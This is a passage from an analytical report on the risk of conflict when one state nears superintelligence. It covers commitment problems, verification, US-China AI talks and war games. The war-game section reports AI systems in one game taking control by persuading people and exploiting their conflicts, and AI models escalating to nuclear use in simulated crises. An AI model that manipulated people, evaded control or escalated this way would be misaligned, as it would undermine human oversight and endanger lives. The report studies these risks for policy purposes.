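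The 40 percent figure is hard to estimate precisely. Chan attributes China's emphasis on efficiency and adoption partly to its shortage of chips and capital, so Beijing might race for AGI if it had more of both. A secret project could exist alongside the public programmes. Domestic chips would also be useful whether Beijing was concerned about superintelligence, an invasion of Taiwan or another round of American sanctions.

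Official rhetoric adds little to the mixed Chinese statements about superintelligence. In September 2026, the state newspaper Global Times reported that Chinese experts had criticised the American "winner-takes-all" view of AI (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). A state that is behind has good reason to make this criticism whether or not it believes it, since the argument might persuade the leader to slow down.

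Europe's conduct is even weaker evidence of how states would respond to a decisive gap. The United States protects most of Europe, so European governments can fear losing access to American AI without fearing that the United States will disarm them. They may be spending modestly because they expect the gap to stay manageable, or because the EU's 27 governments cannot agree on who should pay.

Timing is also a problem, because Beijing set most of these policies before METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and large programmes change slowly. Stronger evidence would be steps that a government has little reason to take unless it expects a breakaway, such as taking chips from profitable companies for a single state project or ordering laboratories to stop publishing their models. The October draft moves slightly towards such an order, but it exempts technology that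 is already public, which suggests that Beijing still values foreign users more than secrecy.

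## Reassurance and agreements between the leader and the state behind

A state that is behind has reason to be patient only if it expects to survive the leader's success. The leader benefits from encouraging that expectation, because a frightened nuclear power might attack, and even a war the leader won could harm it far more than a promise would. Patell and Guest therefore examine a strategy of restraint, in which the United States shows that it would not threaten another country's survival even if AI made this easy. As a precedent, they note that Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces during the Cold War to keep the balance stable rather than to win a war.

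### Why the leader's promises are hard to believe

The leader faces the commitment problem because it will later be strong enough to break its promises. Patell and Guest analyse this as a game in which the leader is either restrained, and would gain nothing by dominating its rival, or aggressive, and would gain a great deal. Only the leader knows which type it is. It sends a signal, such as a promise or a payment, and the rival then attacks or holds back. If the rival holds back, the leader gets a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it.

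Suppose each side would lose 20 in a war, while domination would make the rival lose 100 and an aggressive leader gain 50. The rival should attack if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20 percent (20/100).

A leader can't reassure its rival by spending money to look peaceful. A restrained leader would pay up to 20 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 70, because it would also gain 50 later. An aggressive leader would match any sum that a restrained one would pay, so the rival learns nothing from the spending.

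A penalty for breaking the promise can work. If the penalty for dominating its rival were at least 50, even an aggressive leader would hold back, and the rival would not need to know which kind of leader it faced. But the penalty has to hurt after the leader has become much richer and stronger, when sanctions or a bad reputation may hardly matter to it. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem.

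They also describe a type-shift problem, which is that intentions change. Voters can replace a cautious president with an aggressive one, and a cautious president may be tempted once domination becomes possible. If a restrained leader has a chance p of turning aggressive before it gains its advantage, the rival holds back only if

p ≤ c / V,

where c is the rival's cost of war and V is its loss from domination. In the example the limit is 20 percent, and a 5 percent chance of change each year would exceed it within five years. The formula applies to a rival that relies on the leader's good character. A large enough penalty would restrain an aggressive successor too.

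### Four kinds of costly signal

A costly signal is an action meant to convey a state's intentions by placing a burden on it that a state with other intentions would not accept. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds, according to when the leader bears the burden and whether its later conduct changes the size of that burden.

| Signal | When the leader pays | AI example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
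| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other states' sovereignty | Nobody may be willing or able to punish it |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Starting a research programme to make government AI obey published rules | An aggressive leader would pay too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Funding that programme every year | An aggressive leader would pay too |
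| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the cost back by keeping its promise | Placing AI chips in a country that could seize them | The stake may be too small |

American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the result seemed to benefit the United States. Congress could increase the domestic penalty by requiring its approval for a first strike, though the wording would matter. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so similar wording might not cover an attack by AI systems, which might use no soldiers and end within a day. New rules for AI weapons could also backfire by suggesting that the leader was about to acquire them.

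The chip deposit is the most promising of the four examples because the leader would suffer a material loss if it broke the agreement, regardless of public opinion. The leader could leave the chips abroad indefinitely because it could keep using them remotely, whereas a deposit returned on a fixed date would protect the rival only until then. A bigger difficulty is that the deposit could shrink relative to the leader's economy. If it were worth 5 percent of that economy and AI made the economy ten times larger, the deposit would be worth only 0.5 percent unless the leader kept adding chips.

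An aggressive leader might also try to take the chips back by force. The host could destroy them at the first sign of an attack, so the leader would have to strike its rival and the host at the same time. A small state trusted by both sides might gain investment and influence by acting as host, but it would also become a target.

### Removing the option to dominate

The leader could go further and make it impossible for itself to dominate the rival, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI systems that lack the ability to overpower another state, or that refuse to help do so even when their own government orders them to. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. The rival would also need proof that the leader had no secret models without the restriction.

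Even a perfect restriction on today's models might not be enough. A model that refused to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that people then used in weapons. It could also help build a more capable successor that did not refuse. Patell and Guest consider requiring each model to pass the restriction on to its successor, but a developer might then be unable to correct a mistake.

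An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. It has to detect correctly whether an attack has happened, and both sides would have reason to deceive it. Other restrictions on weapons might be simpler. For example, a missile that switches itself off over the rival's territory only has to track its own location.

Another idea is automatic punishment, such as cutting the power to the leader's military data centres if sensors detect that it has struck first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked in a similar way: if a party complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. The sanctions returned in 2025, although Russia and China rejected the move. An automatic system for AI would be riskier, because a forged signal could disarm a leader that had kept its promise. Patell and Guest think the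 United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today.

### How uncertainty helps

These obstacles are largest when the state behind is certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage. In practice, the state behind may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the leader will reach it, or that the leader would use it. Patell and Guest argue that each doubt reduces the reassurance the leader must provide.

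In the example, the rival attacks if the overall chance of domination is above 20 percent. That chance is the probability of a decisive advantage multiplied by the probability that the leader would exploit it.

| Chance that the leader gains a decisive advantage | Rival holds back if it thinks the chance of exploitation is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 60% | 33% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 25% | 80% |
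| Under 20% | Any level |

After two independent signals, the ministers put the chance of a decisive shift at about 14 percent. With the losses assumed here, they would not attack even if they were sure the rival was hostile. If their estimate rose to 40 percent and they thought the rival 60 percent likely to exploit the shift, the chance of domination would be 24 percent and they would attack. Modest measures that lowered the 60 percent to 45 percent would reduce the chance of domination to 18 percent, and they would not attack. Reassurance might also be needed only until the state behind catches up.

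This reasoning assumes that a government weighs probabilities. Kreps's warning about ambiguity concerns governments that assume the worst when they cannot tell what a rival intends. Such a government always treats the chance of exploitation as close to 100 percent, so small gestures achieve little.

### Combining promises with protection

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller groups the ways to avert an attack on an AI project into three approaches. "Protect and preempt" makes an attack look likely to fail, "threaten and respond" makes its consequences look too severe, and "reassure and reward" makes peace look better by comparison.

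Protection includes hiding, hardening and duplicating sites. It does not depend on anyone believing a promise, but the leader has to pay for it in advance, and the attacker will look for whatever remains exposed. Mueller also counts striking the attacker's forces first as protection, though this could start the war the leader was trying to prevent. Retaliation may be cheaper for a country that already has large armed forces. It is a weak deterrent when the leader cannot tell who damaged its project, or when the damage is too small to justify a serious reply.

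Rewards work best if they continue for as long as the rival behaves well. They might include joint research or exchanges of technology. Mueller suggests that even a multinational AI project without China could reassure Beijing a little, if Beijing expected America's allies to have a moderating influence.

Some of these measures conflict. A leader cannot make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them vulnerable to prove its good intentions. Sharing technology reduces suspicion but may help the rival to attack. Tracing cyberattacks more accurately has no such drawback, since it helps deter attackers without threatening anyone else.

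Frelinger and Mueller rely mainly on protection. Their "Rideout" strategy calls for making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. It aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. It doesn't depend on trust between rivals, which is a great advantage while relations are poor. But it does little to ease a rival's fear of being dominated, and some counters to new weapons could look like preparations for war.

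Mazarr relies more on promises. Under his "Resilient Equilibrium", states would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would also improve its intelligence on AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its whole society for AI-related harm. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so no single moment would bring complete dominance. The main dangers would then be accidents and misuse, which bombing a rival's data centres would not prevent.

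Mazarr accepts that a single clear threshold would change his conclusion. The speed-up METR found at Anthropic makes a long, gradual transition harder to count on, though it is not such a threshold. His plan also works better between equals. If the leader keeps investing to preserve a large lead, it undermines its promises because, as Mueller warns, foreign governments believe actions over words. Resilience is the soundest part of the plan, since it would be useful at any pace of progress.

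### Whether both states would choose to slow down

Instead of making promises alone, the leader could agree with the state behind that both will slow down. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two equally capable countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated programme. Accelerating improves a country's chance of getting AGI first, but if either does it, both bear a shared cost from the added danger. Let A and B be the values of coming first and second, x the chance that a country at the normal pace beats one that accelerates, and c the shared cost. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, if

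(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 20 percent, so the left side is 18. If c is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is 30, each prefers the normal pace as long as the other keeps to it.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because the reasons for racing also make it dangerous. Racing makes sense only if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. If it would, rivals have a strong reason to attack the project, and losing control of the system would threaten the state that built it. Whoever controlled the system could also overthrow that state's institutions.

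In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Read in the usual way, their table has these last two figures reversed, but the text makes the intended order clear.)

A state's choice in a trust dilemma depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, it should hold back if it puts that chance above 11 percent. In Abraham and colleagues' example with a shared cost of 30, the chance has to be above 60 percent. A treaty that made each side 50 percent confident that the other would hold back would be enough with the first set of payoffs but not with the second, so calling the race a trust dilemma does not show that trust would be easy to establish.

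Abraham and colleagues also model a race in which AGI might arrive in any round, with smaller returns until it does. If the shared cost is 10 and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, restraint holds if its yearly return is at least 0.9 higher than the return from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it must be at least 8 higher. An agreement is therefore easier to keep while AGI still seems distant, but governments also see the least need for one then.

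Both of these models treat the two states as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one to be ahead. Each state either races, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which in the model means working slowly enough to be completely safe. C is the harm from a catastrophe, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. The paper's formulas give these thresholds when losing is worth nothing and even a small lead matters a great deal.

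| Leader's chance of winning if both act alike | Leader pauses if its rival does, when C is above | Leader pauses even if its rival races, when C is above | State behind pauses if the leader does, when C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 73% | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 88% | Always pauses | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 95% | Always pauses | Always pauses | 3.9 |

A wider gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the state behind less willing. Suppose both think a catastrophe would be three times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If the leader's chance of winning is 73 percent or less, both will pause as long as each trusts the other. At 88 percent the leader pauses regardless, and the state behind races because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion".

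Sharing the benefits of AI could persuade the state behind to pause. If losing safely were worth half as much as winning, the threshold for that state would fall from 3.6 to 1.3, and both states would pause. A leader with a large advantage would therefore have to make a believable promise to share before it could expect its rival to accept a joint limit.

The model has little bearing on a permanent ban, because in it a pause only slows development and one of the states still wins. It also assumes that each state knows the size of the gap. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible as fear of losing control spreads, and cite open letters, opinion polls and international summits. These are good evidence of public and scientific concern, but weak evidence that Washington or Beijing would give up a possible victory.

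### Why inspection is hard

Any joint limit on AI needs a way to detect cheating. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look much the same, so inspectors would have to study algorithms, data and uses closely. This would expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses, because companies and armies both depend on AI. Nuclear inspections are easier to accept because a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's conventional forces.

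Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable by requiring it to have digital watermarks, special chips or separate networks. Companies might join to keep their government customers. American chemical firms had a similar reason to accept the treaty banning chemical weapons, because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. To buy advanced military AI, states outside the cartel would have to adopt its standards, probably with little say in them.

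The cartel would be least useful in the situation the ministers fear, where the first state with AGI gains a massive advantage over the rest. Vaynman and Volpe accept that it would fail in that case because the temptation to cheat would be too strong.

Katzke and Futerman reply that inspectors could look for a superintelligence project without examining all AI, because with present methods such a project would need the very largest data centres. If a state kept its military systems elsewhere, inspectors would learn few military secrets. This is the best answer to the dead zone, although Katzke and Futerman admit that distributed training or more efficient methods would weaken it. Another difficulty is that a company can use the same model, in the same building, to serve customers and to automate its research.

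Inspectors can sometimes answer a narrow question without seeing everything. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States stationed inspectors outside a Soviet factory at Votkinsk that made a permitted missile resembling a banned one. The inspectors used X-ray equipment to tell the two apart without studying the whole design.

Under an AI treaty, inspectors could re-run a random 1 percent of a data centre's work on a sealed computer that reports only whether the results match the owner's records. If the owner had disguised 300 pieces of forbidden work, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent.

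Such checks would miss chips that the owner had never declared. To cover hidden sites as well, Baker and colleagues propose combining security features in chips with separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers, so that no single method has to catch everything. Inspections can also be slow without much risk if the hidden project is small. If everyone else paused, a secret project working at a tenth of the old pace would gain only 18 days of progress in six months. Slow inspections would no longer be enough if the project sped up by automating its research.

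### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) nevertheless describes talks in September 2026 as the two countries' first AI dialogue. Those talks took place while President Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails.

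Xi visited the United States that month, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A shared term could help negotiators only if both sides meant the same thing by it.

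Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 for their third summit of the year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said that they had discussed superintelligence with strong interest, but they did not discuss a specific definition. Their public positions still differed, with Trump opposing worldwide rules and Xi asking for cooperation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

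The US government later added that both leaders believed people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). This is broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but neither side has explained how it would work.

The incident channel may be more useful than the promises. Before deciding whether to retaliate for an unexplained cyberattack, a government could use the channel to ask whether a rival's AI had escaped control, though it would still have to judge whether the answer was honest. Regular meetings can also help with the type-shift problem by giving each side repeated chances to notice a change in the other's aims.

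None of these agreements is known to limit the size of the leader's advantage, and none imposes a large penalty for a broken promise. The promise to keep people involved would be especially hard to check, because inspectors could not easily tell an officer who makes the decisions from one who approves whatever the AI recommends. Washington also tightened its controls on AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, and its rule on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres took effect the same day. A Chinese official judging American intentions would probably give these restrictions more weight than the guardrails.

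## What war games show about states that fall behind

No government has yet faced a rival on the verge of superintelligence, so researchers have asked people to imagine it in war games, where teams play states or companies and a referee decides what their moves achieve. Panda and Reddie (2026) describe war games in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* as a way to study human judgement under pressure. On this view, the players' reasons matter as much as their moves, particularly if a game runs only once or twice.

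| Game | Runs | State behind | How players learn of the gap | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | China or the United States | Published research or spying | Spy early, then negotiate or attack near the end |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | The United States, if a Chinese programme succeeds | An intelligence report in the first turn | Speed up, hinder China or seek an understanding with it |
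| Optimal China | 1 | China | They know from the start | Seek a pause, with little to offer |

### Intelligence Rising

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge developed the game Intelligence Rising, mainly for teaching. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had eight to 12 players, divided into teams representing two governments and two technology companies. Each turn represents two years, and in it every team chooses two actions of any kind and decides which AI research to pursue. Teams commit to their moves before seeing the others' moves, and can keep their own secret. The most advanced technology in the game is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

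In war games, the state that is behind usually learns of the gap from published research or by hacking the leader. It begins to spy early, but armed force rarely matters until the end, when in "quite a few games" it attacks to stop the leader from finishing. In a typical case, China and the Chinese company Tencent discover that Alphabet is close to finishing and launch a joint cyber operation to halt its project or steal the technology. A few games ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Military conflict never improved the outcome, because it destroyed data centres and safety research and gave the surviving projects a reason to rush.

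Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that without a treaty protecting its independence, the runner-up sees the leader's success as a threat to its existence and so feels justified in attacking. China was also more likely to attack when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan, mainly to control the chip factories. The invasions set Western companies back but did not stop AI development.

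Negotiations were more common when players portrayed American and Chinese leaders realistically, but the talks usually began late and failed. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, the referee secretly asked each team whether it was keeping the agreement, and usually at least one was not. The best results came when teams recognised the problem early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification. No team delayed its final system because of safety concerns, although the referee offered this choice in almost every game.

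The timing of the attacks and betrayals may partly reflect the game's format. A team that attacks in the last turn is told the outcome but does not have to govern a country through years of retaliation. A real government would give more weight to the aftermath.

### American players and a Chinese programme

In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, which Predd and colleagues ran six times, participants advise a US president whose country may fall behind. Intelligence agencies have reported that China has begun a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asks for government help because it has crossed a threshold that it considers AGI.

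The players learned of the danger at once, but they still had to decide whether a 12-month programme was realistic. They often recommended more investment and looser energy rules, and some wanted to give American laboratories access to classified data. Players who worried more about falling behind than about AI itself wanted to hold back China's progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

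Participants recommend a policy and the scenario then moves to its next event, so the exercise is better evidence of what officials would first want to do than of how a crisis would unfold. It is part of a large series. Girven, also at RAND, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in one year, an average of fewer than six runs per scenario. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds and says the games are meant to prepare decision-makers for such crises.

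### A worried China with nine months left

The AI Futures Project runs war games about the last months before superintelligence. In one game, the American government was more competent and more worried about AI than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause development, and people kept control of AI. In another game, Optimal China, the Chinese government had these qualities instead, and it considered both the risk of human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The teams playing AI companies and Europe acted as they expected the real ones would. Another player represented the AI systems, whose goals might not match what their developers intended.

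This time the AI systems took control easily. The game began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to respond. China wanted a pause but had nothing to offer the American government, which was ahead and not very worried about losing control of its AI.

The two games show how much a bargain depends on what each side can expect without one. In the first, the United States could have kept racing and probably won, so China was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the second, China was likely to lose without a deal, but the leader had no such reason to accept one.

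But these were single games, and a bolder Chinese team might have done better. One participant thought China should have pressed for an agreement much earlier. The AI systems won partly by persuading people and exploiting their conflicts, but another participant doubted that real systems would be as persuasive.

Conventional missile strikes destroyed many of the world's data centres during Optimal China, which made Taiwan more important. If Taiwanese factories normally added 4 percent to the world's computing power each month, the same output would add 8 percent after an attack destroyed half of that computing power. A state that bombed its rival's chips might therefore start a second contest over the factories that could replace them.

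### Games played by AI models

Researchers have also run crisis games in which AI models make the decisions. In Payne's *Shall we play a game?* (2026), two fictional nuclear powers clash over issues such as territory or scarce resources. The models could announce one intention and act on another, and they remembered earlier surprises. According to Panda and Reddie, three leading models played 21 games against one another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, and 16 included threats of strategic nuclear attack.

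Panda and Reddie think the models may escalate because of their training data. Books on nuclear strategy contain much more about threats and resolve than about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on others believing they would.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) suggests that the instructions matter more. League and Dawson had AI models play two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times, and their players could also write their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu. League and Dawson therefore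 can't tell which difference explains why their players were more peaceful than Payne's.

This result also raises a doubt about games with human players. Intelligence Rising gives its teams formal victory conditions, which may encourage them to attack when they are about to lose. A real government, however, can accept surviving in second place.

Other exercises have found AI players more cautious than people. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, compared human and AI teams advising the American president in a crisis over Taiwan. The human teams kept escalating, while the AI teams played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. It was one exercise, but together with Payne's study it shows that models have no consistent tendency to escalate.

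In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) had an AI agent play China in a war game against members of the US Congress. CSIS's *Red Kraken* says the designers trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The game was set during a Taiwan crisis in 2027, and neither side was pulling ahead in AI. Each side divided tokens among ten possible targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software, and won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

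In the first of three moves, the agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. It later turned to logistics software that the Americans had left undefended. Any good player of a token game would attack where the defences were thin, so these moves are weak evidence for CSIS's view that a trained agent can mimic Beijing well. A better test is to ask experts on a country whether the agent's behaviour looks realistic, as NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) set out to do with an AI-played Russia in the Arctic.

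Matlin (2026), in *Position*, objects to using war games played by AI models for planning without auditable evidence that they are safe to rely on. When models play both the states and the referee, their language determines what each side attempts and what happens next. A referee model that describes a minor clash as a disaster could drive both sides to escalate. Matlin would use these games to test AI systems that might influence decisions.

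Games between AI models are poor evidence of how human governments would respond to a capability gap. They may become more relevant if ministers start to rely on AI advisers, because ministers would then need to know whether those advisers tend to recommend attack. Models can also play hundreds of games in hours, so researchers could use them to find which rules lead models to escalate, then test those rules on people.

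### How far to trust the games

A few games can show that an outcome is possible, but not how often it would happen. If no team attacked in six games, the true rate of attack could still be as high as 39 percent, since that rate would produce six peaceful games in a row about one time in 20. If no team attacked in 43 games, the rate could still be as high as 7 percent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report exactly how many times the runner-up attacked, and the referees completed standard reports for only 17 of their 43 games.

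Running a game more times does not correct a bias that every run shares. League and Dawson, writing about repeated games with one AI model, compare this to weighing meat with the butcher's thumb always on the scale. Intelligence Rising could have a similar problem, because the same three people refereed all the games, helped to design the game and wrote the study with a fourth researcher. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limits, but point out that at least 39 of the 43 groups included people working in AI development or governance, or training to do so.

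Few of the players had much experience of how China's government makes decisions. Of the 43 games, 27 took place in Britain or elsewhere in Europe, seven in the United States, one in Singapore and eight online. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that many players felt less comfortable acting as Chinese leaders, although they doubt that more confident players portray leaders more accurately. Even Americans found it hard to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president.

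How a team interprets a move can depend on who its players are. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door Sino-American crisis simulation in which the American team meant to signal restraint, but the Chinese team thought the Americans were preparing for combat. Westerners playing Beijing might well have understood the signal as intended, which would have made the game look safer than a real crisis.

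Referees can also build their own theories into the results. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an Intelligence Rising session in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. That link came from the moderator's judgement, not from anything the Chinese team had done, though it may be right. The United States has tightened its actual chip controls several times since 2022 without provoking an invasion, but it has stopped short of a total ban. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reply that chance and individual judgement decide real crises too, as when Petrov reported an alert from the Soviet warning system as a false alarm.

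Some scenarios also assume the sudden, decisive change they are meant to explore. Optimal China began with superintelligence nine months away, so its players could not find that progress was slow and the danger exaggerated. Intelligence Rising is more open, since several teams often reach the most advanced AI in the same final turn. Its designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected in reality, to challenge players' assumptions, and later found that real progress was closer to the game's pace than to their forecasts. Two Moonshots leaves participants to judge whether being first would bring a lasting advantage.

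### Findings that recur

The best-supported finding is that a state's response depends on how its leaders interpret the gap. All participants in Two Moonshots received the same intelligence report, but those who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive action. The runner-up's attacks in Intelligence Rising seem to have a similar cause. Burdette and Demelash reached the same conclusion without using a war game.

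Late bargaining also went badly in Intelligence Rising and Optimal China. These games are only partly independent evidence, because people worried about catastrophic AI risk designed both. But the successful pause in the other AI Futures game suggests that timing is only part of the explanation, and that whether the leader wants a deal matters a lot.

Small states had little influence in either series. Early versions of Intelligence Rising included teams without advanced AI that could do so little they barely affected the result. This may be realistic, but it also reflects which actions the designers thought important. A team playing the Netherlands might matter much more in a game that let it withhold chipmaking machines.

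Other results depend heavily on the design of a single game. In Intelligence Rising, China was usually at least as careful about safety as the United States, and more predictable, but this reflected how the mostly Western players imagined Beijing. The AI takeover in Optimal China depended on highly persuasive AI systems. Designers could test the runner-up's attacks more directly by running the same scenario with and without victory conditions, and with former Chinese officials playing Beijing.
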